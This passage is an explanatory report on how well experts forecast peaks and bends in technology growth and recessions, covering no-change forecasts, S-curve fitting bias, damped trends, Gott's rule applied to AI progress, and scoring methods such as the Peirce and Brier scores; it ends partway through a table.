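# How well experts forecast peaks and bends in technology growth, and why their forecasts stay near current levels

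## What a turning point is, and what it means to forecast the current level

Anyone who forecasts a growing technology has to judge how long the growth will continue. A *turning point* is the date at which a series of figures, such as yearly sales of a machine or a country's use of electricity, changes direction or clearly changes its pace of growth. Forecasters can fail to predict a turning point that comes (a *missed turn*) or predict one that does not come (a *false alarm*).

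Recessions are the plainest example of a missed turn. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) found that for 148 of 153 recessions, the average forecast in April of the year before was still for growth. Solar power is an example of a false alarm. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* (Koomey) describes a scenario that the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeated in edition after edition of its yearly energy outlook. In that scenario, installations of solar panels stop growing at once and stay flat, but real installations kept climbing.

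The forecasters in these two cases made opposite errors, but both groups carried forward a figure that was normal at the time. The economists used an ordinary rate of growth, and the energy modellers used a yearly amount of building. The complaint that experts "just forecast the current level" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which level.

### Peaks, bends and lead time

A *peak* is a turning point after which the quantity falls. A *bend* is a turning point after which the quantity keeps growing, but clearly slower or faster than before.

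Peaks are easier to agree on than bends. An and colleagues count any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, but a bend has no threshold as natural as zero, so somebody has to decide how much slower is "clearly slower", and for how long. For example, it is hard to tell whether forecasters missed a bend after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, forecasts of global growth made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. That looks like an unforeseen slowdown, but the same article notes that growth forecasts are habitually too optimistic, and more so the further ahead they reach, so some of the gap would probably have been there without any bend.

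*Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, and it greatly affects any score. Each month the firm Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters for a country's growth this year and next, so there are 24 forecasts for any one year, from January of the year before to December of the year itself. In forecasts made by October of the recession year, An and colleagues counted 35 missed recessions instead of 148. The drop is less impressive than it sounds because most of the year was over by then. Energy forecasters often look much further ahead. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, count a forecast as long-term only if it looks at least two decades ahead.

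### Three senses of "the current level"

A *no-change forecast* is a forecast that a specified quantity will stay at its latest value. The forecaster has to specify the quantity because a growing technology has at least three current levels: the total that exists, the amount added each year, and the growth rate of those additions.

Suppose a country starts with none of a device and installs 10 units in the first year, then 14, 20 and 28 in the next three. The total is now 72, the latest yearly addition is 28, and additions are growing by about 40 per cent a year (28 is 1.4 times 20). Three forecasters all expect things to stay as they are, but each means something different by that.

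| What stays put | Additions in the next three years | Total at the end of each year |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 0, 0, 0 | 72, 72, 72 |
| Yearly additions | 28, 28, 28 | 100, 128, 156 |
| The growth rate of additions | about 39, 55, 77 | about 111, 166, 243 |

Forecasters rarely hold the total fixed for installed equipment, because that would mean building stops immediately. For a measure of performance, though, a no-change forecast ordinarily means that the total stays fixed. An example is a forecast that next year's best score on a test will equal this year's.

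Most of the confusion comes from forecasts of constant additions. Such a forecast is a flat line on a chart of yearly additions but a rising straight line on a chart of totals, where it can pass for a confident forecast of growth. Yet it breaks sharply with the past, because additions that had been growing by 40 per cent a year suddenly stop growing. The size of the error also depends on the chart, so critics and defenders of the same forecast can each pick the one that suits them. If the old growth continues, the forecast for the third year is 64 per cent too low on additions (28 against 77) but only 36 per cent too low on the total (156 against 243), because the 72 units already in place count towards both the forecast and the actual total.

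Writers on solar power sometimes confuse total capacity with annual additions. In Wind-Works' *Solar Growth Actual Versus Weo*, the chart shows annual additions in gigawatts, but the text describes the IEA as projecting that solar *capacity* would more or less level off. The projections showed additions levelling off, whereas capacity levels off only when new panels no more than replace old ones.

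The same turning point can also be a peak in one series and a bend in another. If additions in the example fell from 28 to 24 and then 20, they would have peaked, while the total would only have bent, rising from 72 to 96 and then 116.

*Trend extrapolation* is the forecast that the recent rate of growth will continue, as in the bottom row of the table. It is therefore a no-change forecast about the growth rate instead of the amount. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as finding the line or curve that best fits the past data and extending it, and says that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Under that definition, someone who fits and extends an S-shaped curve is also extrapolating, even though the curve flattens.

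Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, argued that statistical forecasting always assumes that something in the data stays constant, and that forecasters tend to forget this or leave it unsaid. Saying that a forecaster "assumed no change" is therefore not very informative unless we also know what they assumed would stay constant.

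Readers also add assumptions of their own. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, pointed out that publishing a current growth rate or doubling time tempts people to assume it will last. A statistical agency can disown that inference by calling its numbers a projection, which works out the consequences of a set of assumptions, and leaving readers to treat them as a forecast. The IEA's solar scenario is conditional in this way because, as Koomey explains, it assumes that governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire. That is a fair defence against some criticism, but it does not explain why growth should stop under the same policies that had accompanied it so far.

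### The pattern and its possible causes

*Trend damping* means forecasting less change than the past trend implies, whatever the cause. One can check for it by comparing a forecast with an extension of the past trend. *Anchoring* is the psychological claim that people start a judgement from a salient value, such as the latest figure, and move too little away from it. *Diagnostic Expectations, Anchoring, and Actual Expectations*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, recounts the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that this happens even when people have just picked the starting number at random.

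The pattern alone does not establish this cause. Forecasts near the current level can be accurate. The trade magazine pv magazine reported a study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate and those of solar power were far too low. When a series tends to return to its average, forecasters can also stay too close to the latest figure because they overreact to it. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast stable random series and found that they gave the most recent observation too much weight, especially where its influence faded quickly.

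At least four other explanations compete with anchoring. First, forecasters may be statistically cautious. A forecaster who combines a prior expectation with a noisy new measurement should usually end up between the two, as Rasmusen (1992) explained for estimates of a project's profitability, so a muted forecast is not necessarily a mistake. Second, forecasters may be slow to use new information. An analysis of more than 35,000 growth forecasts from 36 countries, published by the World Economic Forum (2014), describes the average forecast as sluggish. Third, forecasters may have an incentive to be cautious. An and colleagues suggest that they may lose more reputation by wrongly calling a recession than they gain by rightly calling one. Fourth, a model's assumptions may determine the forecast before anyone exercises judgement. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model caps the share of solar and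 wind power in the grid, though he adds that it is unclear why such a cap should take effect in the first year of a scenario.

One flat forecast is compatible with all of these, but a long record, or an experiment, can help to separate them:

- If caution is the reason, the forecasts should be hard to beat with the information available at the time.
- If forecasters update slowly, one revision should predict the next, in the same direction.
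- Fear of a false alarm should suppress forecasts of bad news more than forecasts of good news.
- A constraint inside a model should give the same shape of curve each time, however much the latest data have changed.
- Anchoring proper requires evidence that the starting figure itself pulled the forecast, which is hard to get outside a laboratory.

Several causes can also operate at once. An and colleagues give too little information, poor incentives and slow revision as possible reasons why economists miss recessions. They treat these reasons as compatible and do not claim to have explained the misses.

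### Assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher gave an early statement of the problem for long-range forecasting in *Forecasting* (1978). He examined expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology over a fifty-year period, to see how accurate they were and which way they erred. He called reliance on outdated core assumptions *assumption drag*. A core assumption is a belief about what drives a series, for instance that energy use grows in step with the economy.

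New data do not fix the problem. According to Koomey, the IEA updated the starting point of its solar scenarios to the latest installations each year, then drew much the same flat line from it. Anchoring on the latest figure could explain a single edition, but the repetition across editions points at least as strongly to an old assumption about what makes solar power grow.

Other writers adopted the term. In *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, Light (1985) listed assumption drag as one of four reasons why forecasts for the American public pension system had gone wrong, along with the social and economic environment, technique and politics. The list usefully separates stale assumptions from poor technique, because a forecaster can have either without the other.

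Craig and colleagues give a good example of stale assumptions in energy forecasting, though they do not use Ascher's term. After the 1973 oil embargo, the American economy used energy more efficiently. Forecasters who assumed that the historical relation between economic growth and energy growth would continue were badly wrong, and actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters had projected in the 1970s. Craig and colleagues also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, reproduced the results of the institute's multiyear, multimillion-dollar study of energy supply almost exactly, using some of its key input assumptions and a hand calculator, which showed that the large model had added very little to its builders' initial assumptions.

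*How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions* (Engelke, Heinisch and Schult, 2019) examined forecasts of German output and found that over 75 per cent of the squared errors moved together with squared errors in the underlying assumptions. If all the assumptions had been correct, the typical error (the root mean squared error) would have fallen by about a quarter, from 1.52 to 1.13 per cent. The shared movement doesn't prove that wrong assumptions caused the forecast errors, because a world crisis can upset both. These are also yearly economic forecasts, which are very different from Ascher's long-range ones.

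Assumption drag is hard to diagnose fairly because any assumption looks outdated once it has failed. Ascher warned more generally, in a passage that Craig and colleagues quote, that forecasters can see in hindsight which approach would have suited a past technology and still not know which to use for a present one. Nobody in 1970 could have known the date of the oil embargo. It is fair to fault forecasters for assumption drag only if evidence against the assumption was already available when they relied on it, as it increasingly was for energy forecasters in the later 1970s.

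### Why economic forecasts come in

This report on technology forecasts also covers recession forecasts because they are the longest scored record of turning-point forecasts. Economists have forecast the same quantity for the same countries, on a regular calendar, for decades. Zarnowitz's *Forecasting Economic Conditions*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is an older review of that record. An and colleagues could check forecasts for 1,306 country-years, 153 of which were recessions. A single technology may have only one bend to forecast, which is little evidence for judging a forecaster's skill.

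A poor record on recessions does not by itself show that a bend in a technology's growth is equally hard to forecast. Recessions often follow sudden shocks, while engineers may see a technology approaching a limit years in advance. An economy also usually recovers after it shrinks, but a technology's growth may slow permanently.

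## Why a sound forecast can look flat, and why a bend is hard to see in advance

Even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the data will often publish a nearly flat forecast. This is partly because a single-number forecast is a kind of average, and partly because the early years of a growth curve contain almost no information about where it will level off.

### Forecasts as averages

Suppose sales of a device are equally likely to stay flat next year or rise by 10 per cent, and the penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of the error. A forecast of either 0 or 10 per cent has no penalty if it is right and a penalty of 100 if it is wrong, for an average of 50. A forecast of 5 per cent has a penalty of 25 in both cases. This is the lowest average penalty possible, so 5 per cent is the best forecast even though sales will not rise by that amount.

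The same holds for any set of possible outcomes. If Y is the outcome and f the forecast, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

Here E[Y] is the average of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows, and Var(Y) measures how widely they spread. The forecaster cannot change Var(Y), but can reduce the other term to zero by setting f equal to E[Y].

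Over many occasions, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the best forecasts plus the variance that the forecaster could not explain. The best forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes unless they are perfect. If the available information explains a quarter of the variance in growth, the standard deviation of the best forecasts is half that of the outcomes. These forecasts will look too flat on a chart, but widening their swings to look more realistic would make them less accurate.

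The extreme case is a *random walk*, a series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero. The average of the possible futures is then the latest value, however far ahead the forecast looks, so the best forecast is no change. If a new forecast is plotted each year, the forecasts form a row of horizontal lines, each starting from the latest value at the time, while the series moves away from them.

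The price of coal may be a real example of a random walk. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that over about 150 years its inflation-adjusted price stayed within a factor of three or so and showed no long-term trend, and they could not rule out a random walk. By contrast, the price of a watt of solar module capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. A series like that has *drift*, a steady average change in addition to the random shocks, and the best forecast has to include it. The random-walk argument for a flat forecast therefore holds only where past data show no trend worth extending.

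### Why a competent forecaster may never call a downturn

Recessions occurred in roughly one in eight of the country-years that An and colleagues examined. At that rate, 160 years would contain 20 recessions. If the best available warning sign appeared in 25 of those years, and a recession followed in 10 of the 25, the sign would raise the chance of a recession from 12.5 to 40 per cent. That would be useful, but growth would still be the more likely outcome whenever the sign appeared.

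A forecaster who reports only the most likely outcome will therefore predict growth every year and be wrong 20 times. One who predicts a downturn whenever the sign appears will raise 15 false alarms and miss the other 10 downturns, making 25 errors, five more than the forecaster who always predicts growth.

Forecasting the average makes little difference. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a normal year and shrinks by 2 per cent in a bad one. If a warning sign puts the chance of a downturn at 40 per cent, the average forecast is still 1 per cent growth. It turns negative only when that chance passes 60 per cent.

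Either kind of forecast leaves out a lot of information. The chance of a downturn is about 7 per cent (10 in 135) without the sign and 40 per cent with it, more than five times as high, but a reader who sees only "growth" doesn't learn this. Even though growth is still more likely at a 40 per cent chance of a downturn, preparing for one makes sense for anyone who would suffer more than one and a half times as much harm from a missed downturn as from a false alarm.

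Bends in a technology's growth are rarer, so they are probably even harder to predict. If a bend comes in one year out of 25, an equally informative sign raises the chance of one from 4 per cent to only about 16 per cent.

This argument depends on how good the warning signs are. The 40 per cent is an illustration, and if forecasters had a sign that raised the chance of a downturn to 70 per cent, never calling one would be incompetence. The argument also weakens as the date approaches. It may excuse a forecast made in the spring of the year before a recession, but it is much less convincing for one made in October of the recession year.

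### What early data reveal about an S-curve

Many people who expect a technology to level off have a *logistic curve* in mind. This is an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. The date t₀ is the *inflection point*, when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Yearly additions peak then, while the total bends but keeps rising.

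Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 makes little difference:

y(t) ≈ K · exp(−r·t₀) · exp(rt)

This is exponential growth from a starting value of K·exp(−r·t₀). Forecasters can estimate the growth rate and starting value from early data, but they cannot separate K from t₀, because a higher ceiling with a later inflection point can give the same starting value.

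With r = 0.5, one curve has a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point at 10, and another has a ceiling of 1,000 and an inflection point at 14.6. The last column shows an exponential with the same start and no ceiling.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 37 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
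| 15 | 92 | 550 | 1,218 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

At time 4 the first two curves differ by less than 5 per cent. A forecaster whose yearly figures contain errors of 5 or 10 per cent has little chance of telling them apart, and no chance of telling the second from the exponential. Six years later the second curve is almost twice as high as the first, and eventually it is ten times as high.

The growth rate on a logistic curve is r(1 − y/K), so it falls in proportion to y/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. At time 4 it is 47.6 per cent a year on the low curve and 49.8 per cent on the high one. The forecaster has to infer a tenfold difference in the ceiling from that gap of about two percentage points.

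The date of the bend depends less on the ceiling than its height does. Raising the ceiling tenfold, with the early data unchanged, delays the inflection point by only 4.6 years in this example, because fast exponential growth soon produces a tenfold increase. So someone who can bound the ceiling from other evidence, even loosely, can say something useful about when the bend will come. For instance, the share of households that own a device cannot exceed 100 per cent, but measures of technical performance often have no such obvious limit.

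### When the curve is not logistic

Perfectly accurate data would solve this problem only if growth really followed the logistic formula, in which case three points would determine the three unknowns. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that there is usually no reason to assume it does. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve.) They split growth into a part that feeds on itself and a *damping term* that holds it back. In the logistic curve, the damping strengthens steadily from the start, but it could instead stay at zero until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Until then, growth would be purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling.

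This can easily happen when different people adopt a technology for different reasons. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the blog post behind the paper, divides buyers into the familiar groups of innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. The inflection point comes where the early majority gives way to the late majority, but the early data come only from the first two groups. If the later groups behave differently, forecasters can't learn that from the early data. Sandberg and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulated contagion with two populations that differed in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different settings gave the same case numbers for about 18 days and then diverged strongly.

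### Fitted curves tend to flatten too soon

Fitted ceilings are too low more often than too high, so uncertainty is not the only problem. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits typically place the inflection point close to the present, and that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the ceiling is exactly twice the value at the inflection point.

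Marketing researchers had found a similar bias earlier, in models of how new products spread. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien examined the Bass model, which divides buyers into those who act independently and those who imitate others. They noted that the estimated size of the market was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. For twelve real innovations, each 10 per cent rise in the number of adopters went with a rise of about 5 per cent in that estimate.

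They then simulated data from a correct Bass model and saw the same drift, so a wrong formula cannot be the whole explanation. They attributed the drift to having too little data for the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and found that in realistic marketing conditions the model could underestimate the size of the market by 20 per cent. When they tried more flexible models on six innovations, the drift got larger.

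In these results, a computer program fits the curve, so neither concern for reputation nor attachment to a particular figure can explain why the forecast stays close to the current level. An expert's forecast may stay close for the same reason, so anyone who suspects anchoring has to check first whether the expert simply fitted an S-curve.

Forecasts of "peak oil" may be the best-known false alarms associated with such curves. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. According to Sandberg and colleagues, later forecasters kept predicting an imminent world peak while production continued to rise, though not all of them fitted a curve directly. These forecasters had plentiful data and good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite, but knowing that a limit existed did very little to help them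 predict when production would reach it.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tried to quantify the problem with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is fairly encouraging. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, then the uncertainty in the ceiling is below 20 per cent, at a confidence level of 90 per cent. (Theodore Modis later quoted about the same margin at 95 per cent confidence.)

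By the time the data cover half of the curve, growth has already reached its inflection point, so the rule doesn't help someone trying to predict that point. The rule is also partly circular, because a forecaster needs to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. The bias towards early inflection adds to this problem, because a fit to early data will tend to place the halfway point too soon. The margins also apply only if growth is logistic.

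Modis advocates S-curves, which makes his account of their faults more persuasive. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimates that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of them to historical data. He warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. His remedy is to fit the same data several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling within reason, which usually comes from the fit that weights recent data most heavily. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low after ten years. He attributed this to bad luck and correctly noted that the miss was within his stated margin, but it was also in the direction he warns about.

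Sandberg and colleagues tried supplying more knowledge instead. They drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value. The test favoured the method, because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. They add that any single trial is far more uncertain than these averages suggest.

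### An epidemic as a test case

Epidemic forecasts can be tested against daily data, and the cause of an epidemic's growth is well understood. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model of infection to the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. They added a group of people in lockdown to a standard model and estimated from the data the rates at which people entered and left that group. In this model, a lockdown either makes the epidemic shrink or only slows its growth.

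Using figures up to 29 March 2020, they estimated a 26 per cent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. In the other 74 per cent of cases, the epidemic slowed but kept growing. The model's 95 per cent range ran from a flattening curve to exponential growth at a new rate. The model had reproduced the past well in both cases.

The peak came around 18 April. The 26 per cent estimate could still have been right, because events with a 26 per cent chance do happen and because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The episode shows how a forecast of a turn can become obsolete when people respond to the danger it describes.

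Castro and colleagues' most useful finding for technology forecasts is that the curve of infections bent downwards for a time both before a peak and before exponential growth resumed at a lower rate. An observer who correctly saw the bend therefore still could not tell whether a peak would follow. This uncertainty persisted even when the researchers fed the model error-free artificial data, and adding more days of data did not always reduce it. Even after the peak, the date at which confirmed active cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

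The virus's spread was hard to forecast because small differences in growth rates compounded over time, and this will affect any process that grows exponentially. Technologies do spread differently from viruses in some ways, and few change course within weeks because of a government order.

### Damped trends

If a trend will end at an unknown date, a sensible forecast falls somewhere between no change and full continuation. *Damped-trend smoothing* is a standard way of producing one. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced it in 1985 as a change to an older method that extends the latest trend in a straight line. The forecast h periods ahead is

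ŷ(t + h) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) · b

where ℓ is the current level of the series, smoothed to remove noise, b is the current trend per period, and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the method extends the whole trend, and with φ = 0 it gives a no-change forecast.

If the level is 100, the trend is 10 a year and φ is 0.9, the forecasts for the next three years are 109, 117.1 and 124.4. After ten years the forecast is about 159, while the full trend would give 200. The forecast never rises above 190.

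One way to justify the formula is to treat φ as the chance that the trend survives each year. Suppose the series rises by b every year while the trend lasts, and stops rising for good when the trend ends. With φ = 0.9, the chance that the trend is still running in year h is 0.9ʰ, so the expected rise in that year is 0.9ʰ·b. Adding up these expected rises gives exactly the damped forecast. Each possible future has a sharp corner, but their average is a smooth curve that starts to flatten at once. So when a forecast flattens from its first year, the forecaster doesn't necessarily expect growth to slow soon.

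Damped-trend forecasts were more accurate on average than undamped ones in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, which compared methods on 3,003 and 100,000 real series. This supports some caution about extending trends in general. It is weaker support for caution about a technology over twenty years, because the competitions asked for forecasts at most six years ahead and most of the series had nothing to do with new technology.

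A damped forecast will also look bad if someone reissues it every year for a series that keeps growing, because each edition flattens out from the latest figure and turns out too low. The damping was reasonable at the start, but as the trend continues, the forecaster should learn from the errors and move φ closer to 1. Repeating the same damping regardless of the results is much harder to defend. The experiments in which people damp trends by judgement raise a similar question about how much damping was appropriate for the series.

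### Trends in the cost of technology

Farmer and Lafond's study gives a reason to damp less when the subject is the cost of a technology. They collected the costs of 53 technologies, placed themselves at successive dates in the past, and forecast what came next using only the data available by then. Their model says that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

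The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology gets cheaper. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest cost plus τ times the estimated drift.

The usual alternative is to fit a straight line to the whole history of log costs and extend it. That method treats an unusually cheap year as a temporary departure from the line, whereas in a random walk it permanently lowers the starting point for later changes. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times, so starting from the latest figure is correct for these series. The forecaster would be making an anchoring mistake if they then allowed for too little drift.

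How the error grows follows from the model. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation s, and the forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past yearly changes, then

variance of the forecast error = s² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast and becomes the larger term at long lead times. The series in the study were often only 15 or 20 points long. With 15 past changes and shocks of 10 per cent a year, the standard error in log cost is about 0.10 after one year, 0.26 after five, 0.41 after ten and 0.68 after twenty.

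These errors are large, but the expected change also grows with time. Suppose costs fall by about 10 per cent a year. After one year the expected fall is about as large as the standard error, so the price could easily go up. After ten years it is about two and a half times the standard error. The forecaster can therefore be more confident that the cost will be below today's in ten years than in one, even though the estimate of its level is less precise. For example, forecasting from 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave a roughly 5 per cent chance that the price of solar modules in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

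Some of the 53 histories contain clear breaks in trend. The model does not predict these breaks, but they contribute to the forecast errors that the study measured, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that they are not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence that long-run cost trends tend to persist. The study covers only unit costs, however, so the result may not hold for other quantities such as sales, which can stop growing while a technology keeps getting cheaper.

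### How long a trend should last

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a trend has lasted T years. A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in *Nature* in 1993 gives even odds that the trend will last at least another T years.

Call the trend's full length D, and let u be the share of it that has already passed, so that T = u·D. The trend will last more than x further years if D is greater than T + x, which is the same as saying that u is less than T/(T + x). If today is a random moment in the trend's life, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and so

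chance of lasting more than x further years = T / (T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives one half. The same formula gives a 95 per cent range for the remaining time, from T/39 to 39T, which is so wide that it mostly shows how little the forecaster knows.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this rule to AI under the name "Lindy's Law". Counting from 2019, it treats the trend of rapid improvement as seven years old, which gives a 22 per cent chance (2/9) that the trend will end within two years. The post offers this as a default for people who distrust every detailed model of AI progress, and says that understanding what drives a trend is better when possible. It says the rule gives how long a process will continue "on average", but seven years is the median remaining time. The mean is infinite under this formula, because the probability of survival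 falls too slowly as the time gets longer.

The result also depends on when the trend began. Starting the AI trend in 2017, another possibility in the post, would lower the 22 per cent to 18. More basically, the rule assumes that the forecaster has no idea how long such trends usually last. An 80-year-old does not have even odds of reaching 160, because we know roughly how long people live. Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with Gott's rule and cite critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves. They also warn against applying it to size instead of time. A quantity on an S-curve is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so halfway up is the least likely place to find it.

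People also rarely pick trends at random moments. They notice a trend once it has run long enough to look impressive, and they may start asking how long it can last because it has begun to falter. In both cases the observer is more likely to be in the later part of the trend's life, when the rule overestimates how much longer the trend will last. Enthusiasts can also pick up a trend in its first few years, when the rule can underestimate it. It is hard to say how far to correct the rule, or even in which direction, without knowing how people select the trends they discuss.

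Under Gott's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a one-in-eight chance of ending within the next year, which is about the frequency of recessions. As with recessions, a forecaster who reports only the most likely outcome will predict continuation every year until the trend ends. The risk under Gott's rule falls as the trend ages, unlike the constant yearly risk behind the damped trend.

### What the theory cannot settle

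None of these formulas describes what forecasters do. A forecaster who has worked out that a series is a random walk will publish the same forecast as one who just copies the latest number.

A longer record helps show whether flat forecasts reflect sound caution, because sound caution should not produce errors that lean the same way across many unrelated series. If forecasts of fifty independent technologies all prove too low, statistical caution is a poor explanation. Twenty yearly forecasts of one technology are much weaker evidence, because a single surprise can make all twenty wrong in the same direction, as when a trend lasts longer than anyone had reason to expect. Nobody knows the true process behind a real technology's growth, so nobody can say exactly how much caution was justified. An experimenter who generates artificial series does know the process, and can measure how far people's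 judgements depart from the best forecast.

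## How turning-point forecasts are scored

People who score forecasts compare them with what happened and with what a simple rule would have predicted. The right comparison depends on whether the forecaster announced a turn, gave a probability, named a date or predicted a quantity.

### Yes-or-no calls

A yes-or-no forecast can end in a hit, a missed turn, a false alarm or a *correct rejection*, in which the forecaster predicts no turn and none comes. For example, if downturns come in 5 of 40 years, and a forecaster who makes one forecast a year predicts 4 downturns, 2 of them correctly, the record is 2 hits, 3 missed turns, 2 false alarms and 33 correct rejections.

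| | Downturn came | No downturn came |
|---|---|---|
| Called | 2 hits | 2 false alarms |
| Not called | 3 missed turns | 33 correct rejections |

This forecaster is right in 35 years out of 40, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Someone who never calls a downturn is right just as often, so this forecaster scores no higher on accuracy despite foreseeing two downturns.

A better measure, called the *Peirce score* or *Kuipers score*, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The *hit rate* is the share of downturns that the forecaster called, here 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal years in which the forecaster called a downturn, here 2 out of 35, or 5.7 per cent. The score is therefore 0.34. It is zero for someone who never calls a downturn or calls one every year, and zero on average for someone who guesses. *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession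 Forecasts* (Lahiri and Yang, 2023) traces the score to an 1884 article by Peirce.

Many of a forecaster's calls can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. In the example the rate is only 5.7 per cent, but half of the calls were wrong. The share of calls that prove right is called the *precision*, and it can be low even when the Peirce score is high. Suppose bends come in 50 years out of 1,000, and a warning sign has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Its Peirce score is a high 0.80, but it appears before 45 bends and in 95 normal years, so only about a third of its warnings are right.

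Lahiri and Yang show that this matters for the *yield spread*, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which is a well-known predictor of American recessions. They found that at thresholds that catch about 90 per cent of recession periods, the spread's precision was so low that it was an unattractive predictor. They think this explains why professional forecasters seem to ignore a signal that does well in other tests.

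Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, offer a way to check whether a record of yes-or-no forecasts is better than luck. Their test compares the forecaster's accuracy with the accuracy to expect if the calls had nothing to do with the outcomes. If downturns make up a share a of all years, and the forecaster calls one in a share c of years, the expected accuracy is

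p* = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − c)

In the example a is 0.125 and c is 0.1, so p* is 0.80, against an actual accuracy of 0.875. The test divides this gap by its standard error. The documentation of the software library statsmodels gives the full formula for n forecasts with accuracy p:

S = (p − p*) / √(v − w)

v = p*(1 − p*) / n

w = [(2a − 1)²·c(1 − c) + (2c − 1)²·a(1 − a)] / n

Here S is 2.39, above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The numerator is the Peirce score multiplied by 2a(1 − a), so the test and the score measure much the same thing. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (Granger and Pesaran, 2004) established links of this kind between the Kuipers score and tests that finance researchers use to judge market timing. If a forecaster never calls a downturn, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the test can't be used to assess the forecasters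 critics complain about most.

The value of 2.39 also overstates the evidence of skill, because the test relies on an approximation that needs plenty of data. Someone who picked 4 of the 40 years at random would get at least 2 right about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive, but few statisticians would call it significant.

### Probabilities

Forecasters can give the probability of a downturn instead of predicting "downturn" or "no downturn". The standard way to score these probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a downturn and 0 for none. Lower scores are better.

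If we group the forecasts by the probability stated, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often downturns followed it. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between how often downturns followed each stated probability and how often downturns occur overall. Resolution is high when the forecaster can tell risky years from safe ones. The last term depends only on how common downturns are, so the forecaster can't affect it.

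The imaginary warning sign from the discussion of recessions shows how the parts work. It appeared in 25 years out of 160 and preceded 10 of the 20 recessions. Here are four ways to forecast those 160 years:

| Stated chance of a recession | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.109 |
| 40% after the sign, otherwise 7.4% | 0 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
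| 100% after the sign, otherwise 0 | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.156 |

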